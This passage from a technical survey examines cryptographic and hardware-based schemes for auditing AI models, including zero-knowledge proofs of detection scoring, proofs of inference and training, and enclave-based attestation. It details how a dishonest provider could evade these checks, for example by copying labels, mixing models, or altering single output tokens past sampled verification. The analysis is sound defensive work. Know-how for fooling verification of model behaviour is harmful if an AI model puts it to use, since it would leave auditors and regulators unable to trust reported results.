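The authority also writes the pass rules as a circuit, which is a fixed set of equations that the proof must satisfy. It generates the keys for making and checking proofs, and it can later order a vehicle to open a commitment.

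### What counts as a pass

A detection consists of a box around part of the image, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The authority holds the true boxes and classes and marks some objects, such as pedestrians and red lights, as safety-critical.

A detection matches a true object if they have the same class, the detection's confidence reaches a threshold and their boxes overlap enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their overlap is 0.67, which is enough if the overlap threshold is 0.5.

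Each true object can be matched only once, and the most confident detections choose first. Ten boxes around the same pedestrian therefore count as one match and nine errors. For each image, the vehicle has to reach two pass marks:

- precision: matches ÷ detections ≥ τ₁
- recall: matches ÷ true objects ≥ τ₂

The detector also has to find every safety-critical object. Falling short on any one image fails the whole audit, so total recall alone doesn't determine the result. Suppose five images contain four objects each, each image requires 70% recall, and the detector finds 15 of the 20 objects. It meets the recall requirement if it misses one object per image, which gives 75% on each, but fails if it misses all four objects in one image and one in another.

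### Inside the circuit

The verifier sees these public inputs:

- the hash of the challenge images
- the true boxes and classes
- the confidence and overlap thresholds, and the two pass marks
- scaling factors, which turn decimals into whole numbers
- a timestamp and a random nonce
- the domain tag
- the commitment to the detections
- a flag, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail

The private inputs are the detections and a 128-bit secret, which serves as the salt. Hasan and colleagues also list the vehicle's hardware ID as private, but it matters only for the signature. The circuit then works as follows:

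1. It hashes the challenge images, which the authority built into it as constants, and checks that the result equals the public dataset hash.
2. It goes through each image's detections in order of confidence and counts the matches. The vehicle sorts the detections beforehand, because checking an order takes fewer equations than producing one.
3. It compares the counts with the pass marks. Division is awkward in this kind of arithmetic, so the circuit multiplies instead. With a precision mark of 90%, for instance, it could check that 100 × matches is at least 90 × detections.
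4. It sets the flag to 1 only if every image passes and no safety-critical object is missing.
5. It checks that the domain tag is the one for model audits, and computes the commitment.

The proof is valid whether the flag is 1 or 0. A vehicle that fails can produce a valid proof of its failure, so a verifier that checks only validity would accept it. The project's published code demonstrates the other application. Its sample output reports separately whether the proof, the signature and the data packet are in order, but none of those results is the flag.

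That other application also shows how a circuit can differ from the written rule it is based on. A vehicle proves that it is keeping a safe distance from a stop sign (25.6 metres at 30 miles an hour). The rule counts the vehicle as safe if it has detected the sign with enough confidence and is far enough away. The circuit counts it as safe if it is far enough away or has not detected the sign with enough confidence. A vehicle that is too close to a sign and detects it with too little confidence is therefore unsafe under the rule but safe under the circuit, and the proof uses the circuit's condition. A comment in the circuit suggests that this was deliberate, but a verifier who had read only the rule would be misled.

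### The commitment, the tag and the signature

The commitment in the model audit is

c = Poseidon(tag; N; detections; time; nonce; secret)

where N is the number of images. Poseidon is a hash function designed for the arithmetic that proof systems use, so it needs far fewer equations than SHA-256. Outside the circuit, where this advantage disappears, the system can use an ordinary hash such as SHA-256.

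The tag is 0x01010000, four bytes written in base 16:

| Byte | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | Application: model audit |
| 2 | 01 | Operation: making a commitment |
| 3 and 4 | 0000 | Counter, reserved for version numbers or for indexing commitments |

Signatures in the same audit change the second byte to 02, which gives 0x01020000. The stop-sign application uses 00 as its first byte. A commitment therefore can't be mistaken for a signature, and a message signed for one application is invalid in the other.

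After making the proof, the vehicle signs a message that consists of:

- the signature tag
- a hash of the circuit's equations
- a hash of the key for checking the proof
- a hash of the vehicle's digital certificate, which links its identity to its signing key
- a hash of the proof
- the commitment, the timestamp and the nonce

The verifier rebuilds this message from the data it has received and what it already knows, rather than getting it from the vehicle. It then checks the signature against the rebuilt message. This is a sensible precaution because the verifier can take the proof-checking key from the authority instead of trusting the vehicle's copy.

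The signed message doesn't directly include the pass flag, the true labels or the pass marks. An outsider still can't change them, because the proof is valid only for the public inputs it was made for. For example, changing the pass flag from 0 to 1 would make the proof fail.

### How well the commitment hides the detections

Hasan and colleagues prove binding by the usual reduction to hash collisions. Their game is slightly stricter than the standard one, because the attacker also wins by opening a commitment to the same detections with two different secrets. *Commitment Schemes*, a set of online notes, calls this stricter property strong binding.

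Their theorem about hiding is wrong as stated. It gives the attacker in the hiding game an advantage of exactly zero over blind guessing. But an attacker who can compute the hash can try one secret after another with both candidate lists until something matches. The usual bound, given in Purdue University's *Random Oracle Model, Hashing Applications*, allows for this. An attacker who computes q hashes guesses correctly with probability at most

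1/2 + q/2ⁿ

where n is the length of the secret in bits. The hiding proof in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) rests on the same count: a guesses hit the secret with probability at most a divided by the number of possible secrets.

The zero comes from treating the commitment as independent of the detections, but it looks independent only until the attacker tries the right secret. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ secrets with each list and would almost always win. If the hash has about 2²⁵⁴ possible outputs, as is common in these systems, the probability that some secret would make the wrong list produce the same commitment is only about 2⁻¹²⁶.

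The printed game also mistakenly lets the attacker choose the two secrets along with the two lists, so the attacker could hash both and compare. The proof's wording makes clear that the attacker is not supposed to know the secret, as in the standard game.

In practice, the detections are safe, because a 128-bit secret is far too long to guess. The mistake could still hurt someone who relied on the theorem to design a system, because if the advantage were zero, the length of the secret wouldn't matter. They might choose a 32-bit secret, and an attacker can try all 4.3 billion of those on an ordinary computer.

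### A test with five images

Hasan and colleagues tried the audit on 5 images containing 20 objects, 5 of them safety-critical. The detector made 16 detections, 15 correct and 1 false, for an overall precision of 94% and recall of 75%. It failed the audit because it found only 4 of the 5 safety-critical objects.

They timed three programs that do the same job, on a machine with an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card. The figures are averages over 100 runs, in milliseconds:

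| Program | Preparing the witness | Making the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnarkJS (JavaScript) | 479 | 2,132 | 1,405 |
| rapidsnark (C++) | 81 | 141 | 41 |
| rapidsnark on the graphics card | 33 | 54 | 20 |

Preparing the witness means working out every intermediate value that the circuit's equations refer to. The times don't include running the detector.

With the graphics card, the vehicle needs 87 milliseconds to produce its proof for this tiny test. Proving time is proportional to the number of equations, so 1,000 similar images would take roughly 200 times as long, or 17 seconds, if the job fitted into the card's 8 gigabytes of memory. That would be fast enough for an audit. Busy streets would be harder because the circuit may have to compare every detection in an image with every true object, so ten times as many of each would mean up to 100 times as many comparisons.

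Checking the proof could also become slow. The proof system, Groth16, produces proofs of constant size, but checking them takes longer with more public inputs, and this audit makes all the true labels public. Each object has four coordinates, a class and a safety-critical mark, so 20 objects require 120 numbers and 4,000 would require 24,000. The public labels probably explain much of the difference between the audit's checking time of 20 milliseconds and the stop-sign proof's 1 millisecond. The authority could publish a hash of the labels instead, but the circuit would then have to recompute that hash, which would make the proof slower to produce.

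Five images are also too few to reveal much about the detector. Finding all five safety-critical objects would have been weak evidence, since a detector that misses 45% of such objects still has a 5% chance of finding all five. Hasan and colleagues mention "must detect 99% of pedestrians" as a standard a regulator might set. To show that it meets this standard at the usual 95% confidence level, a detector would have to find 299 out of 299 pedestrians, assuming that misses are independent.

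A larger test would also make the pass rule stricter, because the rule allows no misses. A detector that finds 99% of safety-critical objects has a 95% chance of passing a test with five such objects, but only a 5% chance with 300. An authority that enlarged the test without changing the rule would fail almost every detector this good.

In the experiment, the circuit ran quickly and correctly reported a fail, but this was a single case with honest input.

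### Which element fixes which part of the claim

The table below goes through the seven parts of the insurer's claim, with the test set split into images and labels because the design treats them differently.

| Part of the claim | What fixes it | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | |
| Test images | Dataset hash, in the circuit and the public inputs | Compare it with the authority's hash |
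| True labels | Public inputs | Compare them with the authority's labels |
| Scoring rule | The circuit, with the thresholds and pass marks as public inputs | Compare the circuit's hash and the marks with the authority's |
| Predictions | Commitment c | Check the proof |
| Purpose | Domain tag | Expect the tag for model audits |
| Time | Timestamp and nonce, both chosen by the vehicle | Reject old timestamps and repeated nonces |
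| Score | Pass flag | Check the proof and read the flag |

The comparisons matter because the vehicle supplies the public inputs in its own package. These include the pass marks, so a vehicle could set both to zero and make a valid proof that it reached them. It could also delete the pedestrian its detector missed from the true labels, because the dataset hash covers only the images and nothing in the circuit ties the labels to that hash. A verifier with the authority's list can detect such changes immediately, but a passing car can't if it accepts the package without checking it against the list.

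The dataset hash is also missing from the commitment. Suppose that two years after an audit, the authority orders the vehicle to open c. It then learns the detections, the time, the nonce and that there were five images, but not which five. If it has issued several challenge sets of that size, it can't tell from c alone which one was used.

The full package ties the audit result to the challenge set, provided that somebody kept the package. Its public inputs include the dataset hash. The images are also constants in the circuit, so a different challenge set gives a different circuit with a different hash, and the vehicle signs that hash. This is inconvenient for the authority, which has to generate new keys for each set and record which circuit goes with which images.

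The obvious fix is to add the dataset hash to the formula for c. Alternatively, the authority could leave the formula unchanged and number the challenge sets with the two counter bytes in the tag, giving one set 0x01010001 and the next 0x01010002. An opened commitment would then identify its test set, and the two bytes would provide 65,536 different values.

The tag separates model audits from stop-sign messages, but it doesn't show whether the authority tested the detector for motorway driving or parking, or whether a human driver was supposed to be watching the road.

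The prototype gives even weaker assurance about when a message was created. The vehicle picks its own nonce, so the nonce only helps a verifier recognise a message it has already seen. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest signer can prepare messages in advance and give them future timestamps. They mention challenges from the verifier and attested hardware as possible remedies, but include neither in the design.

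That is understandable for messages on the road, because a car can't wait for a challenge from every vehicle that might be listening. In an audit, the authority has to send the images anyway, so it could send a nonce with them, and the formula for c already has a place for one. But the nonce would only show that the vehicle made the proof after receiving it. The detections could still come from an earlier run, because the circuit accepts them as a finished list.

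All of this assumes an honest authority. Groth16 needs a setup in which someone draws secret random numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements that any verifier would accept. To pass off such a proof as a particular vehicle's result, the forger would also need that vehicle's signing key. A manufacturer that programs its own vehicles may well have the keys, so it would only need the secret numbers.

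Hasan and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. Several organisations could run the setup together so that none of them ever holds the secret numbers, or the designers could switch to a proof system without a secret setup. The circuit would still need to be correct in either case.

### A passing score without a model

The audit's biggest gap is that the circuit does not compute the detections from the images. It hashes the images and scores the detections separately, so the hash identifies a test set but does not show that the vehicle ran any model on it.

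In the five-image test, the vehicle failed because it missed one safety-critical object. That object's true box and class are among the public inputs, so the vehicle could copy them, attach a high confidence score and add the result to its private list. The list would then have 17 detections, 16 of them correct, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 80%, and it would include all five safety-critical objects. The extra match can't lower the precision or recall of any image, so the vehicle would pass. The proof would still be valid because every equation in the circuit holds.

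The vehicle could also leave out the detector altogether and copy all 20 labels. That gives a perfect score.

The authority can prevent copying by withholding the labels until the vehicle has published c, as the insurer's auditor does. This needs no change to the circuit, because the formula for c doesn't involve the labels. The manufacturer could still cheat by running the images through a much larger model in a data centre, or by asking an employee to draw the boxes, which would take a few minutes for twenty objects.

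Opening the commitment later is a weak deterrent, because small shifts can disguise boxes copied from the true labels. Exact copies would look suspicious, since real detectors rarely match the labels to the pixel. But moving a 100 by 100 pixel box two pixels horizontally and two vertically still leaves an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.92, which looks like the work of a good detector.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the vehicle's software "can act maliciously and provide favorable inputs". Elsewhere they are less careful, describing successful verification as assurance that the vehicle computed the inference correctly and suggesting that vehicles could use these proofs to show a regulator that they meet safety standards. But a valid proof with a flag of 1 shows only that the vehicle had a list of detections that reaches the pass marks, and the signature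 shows only which vehicle signed the list.

That is still useful when the verifier trusts the manufacturer to run its detector honestly. The vehicle can then show that it passed without revealing any bounding boxes, and it can't change its list or miscount the matches. A regulator that suspects the manufacturer of cheating gains much less.

Adding a commitment to the detector's weights to the public inputs would not prove that those weights produced the detections. For that, the circuit would have to take the weights and the images and compute the detections itself, which is a proof of inference. Hasan and colleagues decided against this because they consider proving a whole neural network too computationally demanding for a vehicle that has to respond in real time. The 54 milliseconds are possible because the proof covers only the scoring.

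A regulator could wait overnight for a proof about its challenge images, while a car approaching a stop sign has a fraction of a second. The objection that proofs are too slow is therefore much weaker for an audit.

For future work, they propose "proof of execution", which would confirm that both the model and its inputs are authentic. It would rely on trusted hardware, used through software such as OP-TEE, which isolates sensitive code from the main operating system in a protected area of ARM processors. For the audit, that protected area would have to check the challenge images as well as the detector. If it checked only the detector, the vehicle could run the right model on easier images.

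## Prototypes that prove which model made the predictions

A proof of inference supplies what Hermes' Seal lacks, a link between the predictions and a model. Its public statement contains a hash h of the model's weights, an input x and an output y. The private witness is the weights W, and the circuit checks two equations:

H(W) = h

f(W, x) = y

Here f is the calculation the model performs. Both equations use the same W, so the output must come from the committed weights.

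Proving the second equation takes a lot of computation, because the circuit has to cover all of the millions or billions of multiplications a neural network performs. Circuits work with whole numbers, whereas models normally run on decimals (floating point), so developers usually run the proof on a rounded copy of the model. For steps other than addition and multiplication, the circuit looks up the result in a precomputed table.

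### What to hide and what to hash

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, produced the first such proofs for a model that classifies full-size photographs. Earlier systems had managed only small test problems, such as recognising handwritten digits. The provider has three choices of what to keep secret:

- **Hidden input, public weights.** The proof publishes a hash of the input. Someone under a court order could run a known model over private documents and prove which ones match the request.
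- **Public input, hidden weights.** The proof publishes a hash of the weights. This suits the insurer if the auditor's test cases are public.
- **Both hidden.** The proof publishes both hashes. Readers of the certificate see neither the cases nor the weights, but the insurer still sees the cases, since it can't run its model without them.

In each version, the circuit computes the hash from the same numbers that it feeds through the model.

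Kang and colleagues tested MobileNet v2, a family of small image classifiers. On a large cloud server, a proof for one image took 163 seconds with the smallest version and 2,458 seconds (41 minutes) with the largest. Checking a proof took between 0.7 and 10 seconds. These times leave out the weight hash, which adds about as much time as the inference.

They also propose a procedure for an accuracy audit:

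1. The provider publishes its weight hash, and the customer publishes a hash of the test set.
2. Both put money into escrow.
3. The customer sends the test set, and the provider decides whether to continue.
4. The provider returns the outputs, with a proof for each.
5. The customer calculates the accuracy. If it reaches the target, the customer pays for the proofs. If not, the provider loses its deposit.

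This order stops the provider from tuning its model to the test and the customer from swapping in harder cases. The third step is a weakness because the provider can run the test privately before it decides. A provider that would fail will withdraw, so nobody will see a failing proof. An auditor who cares about failures has to record withdrawals too.

Kang and colleagues estimate that testing the smallest MobileNet, including the weight hash, would cost $99.93 with 600 images and $2,494.90 with 14,979, or about 17 cents per image. They chose these sizes so that, with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy overstates the true accuracy by at most 5 points in the smaller test and 1 point in the larger. By the same formula, 1,024 cases would cost about $170 and leave a margin of 3.8 points. An insurer whose model scored 90% could then claim a true accuracy of at least 86%, if the auditor had drawn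 the cases at random from real ones.

### From 1,024 proofs to one score

In that procedure, the customer sees every output and does the counting. An outsider reading a certificate would prefer a finished score, which South and colleagues designed their system to produce. Their software converts a model into a circuit and generates the keys for making and checking proofs. For the most demanding model they tested, the proving key is 219 gigabytes and the verification key is 4.2 kilobytes.

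The provider makes one proof per test case, and can then combine the proofs in three ways. The simplest is to put all the proofs and outputs into a zip file and let readers work out the score. This takes almost no extra work, and readers can also calculate figures that the provider didn't plan to publish, such as separate error rates for men and women. But a competitor could train a copycat model on the outputs.

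The provider can instead make a single proof that all the others are valid. The circuit for this proof runs the verification procedure on each of the smaller proofs. If the circuit also publishes all the outputs, the copying problem remains. In the most private version, the circuit checks that every proof has the same weight hash, compares the outputs with the labels and publishes only the score. Somebody then has to inspect the scoring code, because readers can no longer calculate the score themselves.

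South and colleagues timed single proofs for a range of small models. A proof took 0.1 seconds for a linear regression, 3.1 seconds for a small image classifier and 2,781 seconds for one token (a word or part of a word) from nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that speed, proving one token for each of 1,024 cases would take 33 days on one machine. The provider can spread the work over many machines, because it can run the model first and then prove the tokens in any order.

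Scoring can require its own proof. HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, grades a model by running the code it writes, so a provider that publishes only the score would also have to prove that this code ran correctly.

A provider could even publish a score on a test that nobody else has seen, identified only by its hash. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a score means nothing on its own, but two scores under the same hash are comparable, so a provider could show that its new model scores higher than its old one. It could also prove facts about the hidden test, with the same hash in each proof. The provider could still choose a test that favors the new model, so a hidden test is far more convincing if a regulator wrote it.

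### The values that proofs have to share

The insurer's audit might consist of an inference proof for each case, one scoring proof and later a service proof for each customer's decision. Four values hold these together: the weight hash h, the Merkle root r of the cases and their labels, the commitment c to the 1,024 predictions, and the score s. The proofs establish the following:

- Inference: the weights behind h turn case i under r into prediction i behind c.
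- Scoring: the predictions behind c and the labels under r give the score s.
- Service: the weights behind h turn this customer's claim into this decision.

The verifier, or a circuit that combines the proofs, has to check that each value is the same wherever it occurs. The table shows what the insurer could do if one of them differed.

| Value | Where it differs | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
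| h | From one inference proof to another | Use a different model for each case |
| h | Between inference and service | Serve customers an untested model |
| r | Between inference and scoring | Run the real cases but score them against edited labels |
| c | Between inference and scoring | Score a list that no model produced |
| s | Between scoring and the certificate | Prove 850 and announce 922 |

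Mixing models can raise an audit score substantially. Suppose the insurer has two models that each get 850 cases right and 174 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both models are wrong on only about 30 cases. For every other case, the insurer can submit a valid proof from a model that got it right. It then scores about 994 out of 1,024, or 97%, even though each model would fail the audit on its own.

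Even with r shared, the insurer could prove its easiest case 1,024 times, because a Merkle path shows that a case belongs to the test set but not whether it has already been used. Each inference proof therefore has to include the case's position in the tree, and the verifier has to check that every position from 1 to 1,024 appears exactly once.

Engineers can call two files the same model even though their hashes differ. If the inference proofs use a hash of the rounded weights and the service proofs use a hash of the original file, the two values of h won't match. The insurer would have to use one format throughout or prove that one file is a correctly rounded copy of the other.

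### Checking the model in service

Customers can't wait minutes for a proof of each decision, so South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately, save the witness and make a proof later if someone asks for it. Most answers then never need one. Kang and colleagues calculate that proofs of 366 randomly chosen predictions, costing about $61, can establish with 95% confidence that a provider tampered with at most 1% of its predictions. The number of proofs needed is the same for ten thousand predictions or ten million.

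South and colleagues point out that these later proofs show that the provider has the audited model and that this model gives the disputed output, but not that it produced the output at the time. If a substitute that is cheaper to run agrees with the audited model on 95% of claims, it passes 95% of random challenges, so customers need about 45 challenges for a 90% chance of catching it.

The parties also need a record of which answer is in dispute. In Kang and colleagues' procedure, the customer sends the escrow service a hash of the inputs and answers. As printed, the procedure never has the provider check that hash, so a dishonest customer could submit a hash of an answer it didn't receive and win the provider's deposit. The provider could prevent this by signing each answer together with its input and requiring that signature in any dispute.

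### Extending the chain to the training data

Testing a model doesn't reveal whether its developer trained it on copyrighted photographs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the proofs to cover training, so that audits can answer such questions. In its system, ZKAUDIT, the provider publishes a commitment to each training example, then proves every step of the training and publishes a commitment to the finished weights. Public random numbers determine the order of the examples, because a provider that controls the order can influence what the model learns.

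An auditor can later send any function of the data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof. The audit circuit hashes the weights again, and the verifier compares this hash with the one from the training proof. If they match, the audit used the model that the training produced.

Proving one training step on one photograph took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on how precise the arithmetic was. For complete audits, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost from cloud prices:

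| What the provider proves | Size | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| How highly a film recommender ranks one item, to within 5 points | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| No training photograph resembles a copyright holder's work | 1,020 photographs | $108 |
| Training of an image classifier, cheapest acceptable setting | One training run | $282 |
| How recommendations would change with different inputs | Two training runs | $8,456 |

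The samples in the first row cost less than a hundredth as much as Kang and colleagues' 600 images, because the recommender is a much smaller model. A price per test case therefore means little unless the reader knows which model it is for.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also found that rounding can change a score considerably. The correct label was among the smallest MobileNet's five best guesses for 59.1% of test images when the circuit always rounded down, and for 70.4% when it rounded to the nearest number. So if an insurer proves the score of a rounded model and serves the original, the model it serves has a somewhat different score, even if the insurer is acting in good faith.

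ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. It also can't detect whether someone manipulated the training data before committing to it.

### When an audit uses different data

The comparison of hashes between training and audit is needed because a provider could otherwise train on one dataset and submit another for inspection. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, warn that parties may change their data before an audit, by accident or on purpose. In one of their examples, several banks train a credit model together. A customer is refused a loan based on the model's output and, a year later, asks for an audit of the training data. A bank could leave out the records that show a bias, and even a trustworthy auditor would find nothing wrong, because the auditor sees only the data the banks supply.

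The Arc system gives the customer a short receipt with each prediction. The receipt contains commitments to each bank's training data, the random numbers used in training, the finished model, the customer's input and the prediction. The banks sign the training part, and the model's owner signs the whole receipt. In an audit, the customer must show that the input and prediction match the receipt, the owner must show that the model matches, and each bank must show that its data matches. If something doesn't match, Arc identifies who supplied it. The owner's signature also prevents customers from demanding audits of predictions they never received.

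Arc relies mainly on secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work together on data that none of them can read. At least one computer in each phase has to be honest. If a company trains or runs the model on its own, Arc can't rely on another party being honest, so it requires a proof of training or inference instead.

Checking that the data match the commitments takes the most computation. Lycklama and colleagues report that their method does this up to 10,000 times faster than methods that use hashes or older kinds of commitment. Kang and colleagues had the same difficulty when hashing the model's weights doubled the computation needed for a proof.

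### Opening a random path

All these inference proofs cover every multiplication. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that checks a small random part of the computation instead. The provider first publishes a Merkle root over its weights. For each answer, it runs the model as usual and builds a second Merkle tree over the execution trace, the list of all the numbers that the network's neurons produced.

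The verifier then sends a random challenge, which selects one neuron in the output layer, one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. The provider opens the values and weights along this path, and the verifier recalculates each neuron:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ are the values of the neurons that feed into neuron j, wᵢⱼ are the weights of those connections and φ is a fixed function. The path matters because two related models often produce nearly the same numbers in their early layers. A single random neuron might come from one of those layers and not help distinguish the models, whereas a path always includes the late layers. The path also ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

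Sampling is much faster than proving the whole calculation. With Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, which proves the whole calculation, needed 388 seconds for a proof. The sampled proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The protocol gives up some secrecy for speed. The provider discloses the selected weights, so each proof reveals a small part of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge techniques, but the insurer couldn't use the protocol as it stands.

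The guarantee is also much weaker. It covers a provider that runs a different model that behaves noticeably differently, and honestly commits to that model's trace. If a provider runs the right model but alters a single neuron in a layer of N neurons, each path has at most a 1 in N chance of catching it. With 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. If the paths didn't overlap, the proofs would total 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues describe full protection for language models as an open problem.

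In about 3.5 million path tests on Llama-2-7B, no forged trace came close to the honest one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests measured the distance between the forged numbers and the honest ones. The verifier never receives the honest numbers and checks only whether the numbers it does receive are consistent with each other. A trace can be far from the honest one and still be consistent. For example, if the right model processes a different input, its trace satisfies every equation except those in the first layer.

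### Proving answers from a commercial language model

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) describes an earlier system, FlashProve, that can prove the whole calculation behind the output of a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving takes about 72 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt. But FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, and the real model's answer may differ, especially when two words are almost equally likely. When the answers differ, an honest provider can't prove the one it gave.

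FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, works with the model as it runs. The proof recalculates selected steps and accepts small differences within limits that Song derives from how the hardware rounds numbers. The provider publishes a commitment called model_id, which covers the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. The statement to be proved also contains the request, the response and a nonce from the client to prevent replay.

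The statement has no field for a test set or a purpose. But the auditor, as the client in an audit, could hash the test set's root, the purpose and a random value together and use the result as the nonce.

Every proof fully checks that the provider used the hidden instructions and settings it had committed to, but checks the calculation and the choice of tokens only at random points. The stronger of two modes makes 105 random draws from each of three parts: the processing of the prompt, the generation of the response and the choices of tokens. Every selected point has to pass.

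Song's theorem applies only if at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens are wrong. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model, affect nearly the whole response. But an audit score can depend on one word per response. Suppose the insurer's model writes 200 tokens, the last of which is "approve" or "deny", and the insurer changes only that token. The 105 draws miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁵, or 59%. In this mode, the draws come from a Fiat–Shamir hash that the insurer computes itself, so it can retry in private and would need about two attempts per case. Song states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output.

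The other mode is much better for audits. The auditor first stores a fingerprint of the response and then releases a random seed that determines the draws, so the insurer can't retry. Only 51 draws check the choice of tokens, and they miss a single change 77% of the time. But an insurer with 850 correct answers needs 72 changes to go undetected in order to pass, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million. If each response consists of a single token, even one change would be caught, because every draw lands on that token.

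Song produced proofs for complete responses from two of the Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Random draws | Graphics card | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MB | 7 s |

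For the smaller model, proving in the first version took about 1,009 times as long as running the model, compared with 103 times in the newer version. Song changed the software, the graphics card and the number of draws together, so the improvement isn't due to the software alone. In a separate test with 12 draws, the verifier rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including compressed weights, skipped layers and altered hidden instructions.

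The result for Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a model of that size, but six draws give little security. Only four of them concern the calculation, and a provider that got half of it wrong would go undetected in all four one time in sixteen. With a model of 30 billion parameters, Song tested only one component, which reveals the weights it checks and isn't connected to the answer the user receives. Song also hasn't yet proved that the newer version keeps secret everything it should.

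Recording the data for later proofs slowed Qwen3-4B by 1% to 13%. The proofs take too long to make for every answer, so Song suggests making them for at most 1% of answers, chosen at random. At 570 seconds each, proofs for an audit with 1,024 answers from the smaller model would take a little under seven days on one graphics card.

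## Prototypes that rely on attested hardware

A processor with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, can finish the insurer's audit in hours because it runs the model normally and then signs a short report. The processor usually encrypts the enclave's memory.

### How a chip ties a score to its inputs

When an enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the program it loads, known as the measurement. The program can later ask the chip for a report of this form:

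report = Sign(measurement, data)

The signing key is supposed to stay on the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The program sets the contents of the data field.

The model and the test set often arrive after the program has started, so the measurement doesn't cover them. Instead, the program hashes them and puts the hashes into the data field with the score. The chip signs the report without checking these values, so a dishonest program could fill in the right hashes and a score of 100% without running the model. But the report would also carry that program's measurement, so a verifier can catch the fraud by comparing it with the measurement of a program that somebody has read and approved.

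### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon rents out with its cloud computers. An audit runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts, generates a pair of encryption keys and publishes a report with the public key in the data field.
2. The provider checks the report, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the scoring code and the test set.
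3. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off space that keeps malicious code from interfering with the rest of the program.
4. The code returns a single overall result, such as an accuracy.
5. The enclave hashes the model, and hashes the scoring code and test set together.
6. The chip signs a final report. The enclave publishes the report and the result in a public log and shuts down.

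In the protocol's description, the final report covers the result, but in the printed pseudocode the chip signs only the two hashes and the enclave publishes the score separately. An insurer using that version could present its genuine report with a false score of 922 when the real score was 850. The omission is probably a mistake, since the same pseudocode also recovers the auditor's key from the provider's message, which looks like another error. A developer who copied the pseudocode would still introduce a serious vulnerability.

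The joint hash ties an audit to both its scoring code and its test set. However, if two audits have different hashes, a reader can't tell whether the auditor replaced the questions or corrected a bug in the scoring. Separate hashes for the code and the test set would show which one changed.

To serve customers, the provider loads its model into another enclave, which downloads the audit report, hashes the model and shuts down if the hash does not match the audited model's. Each answer then comes with a signed report containing the model's hash, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit result. The insurer's customers would get evidence that the audited model made each decision, which otherwise requires a proof of inference every time.

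The provider can also audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of both versions. The signed hashes show that the compressed model came from the full one, but the audit score still applies only to the compressed model.

### Speed, cost and accuracy

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave and on a graphics card:

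| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics card, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics card, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave (the second row). With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of the card. The enclave made the processor only 10% slower, but it required renting a larger machine, which doubled the cost. The rest of the gap is the difference between a processor and a graphics card. Some newer graphics cards, such as Nvidia's H100, support protected computing, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as 5 times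 with them.

The summaries had a median length of 38 tokens. At that length, the insurer's 1,024 answers would take just under six hours and cost $2.26, counting only the tokens the model writes. The cryptographic proofs in the previous section would take almost seven days for a model one-thirteenth the size.

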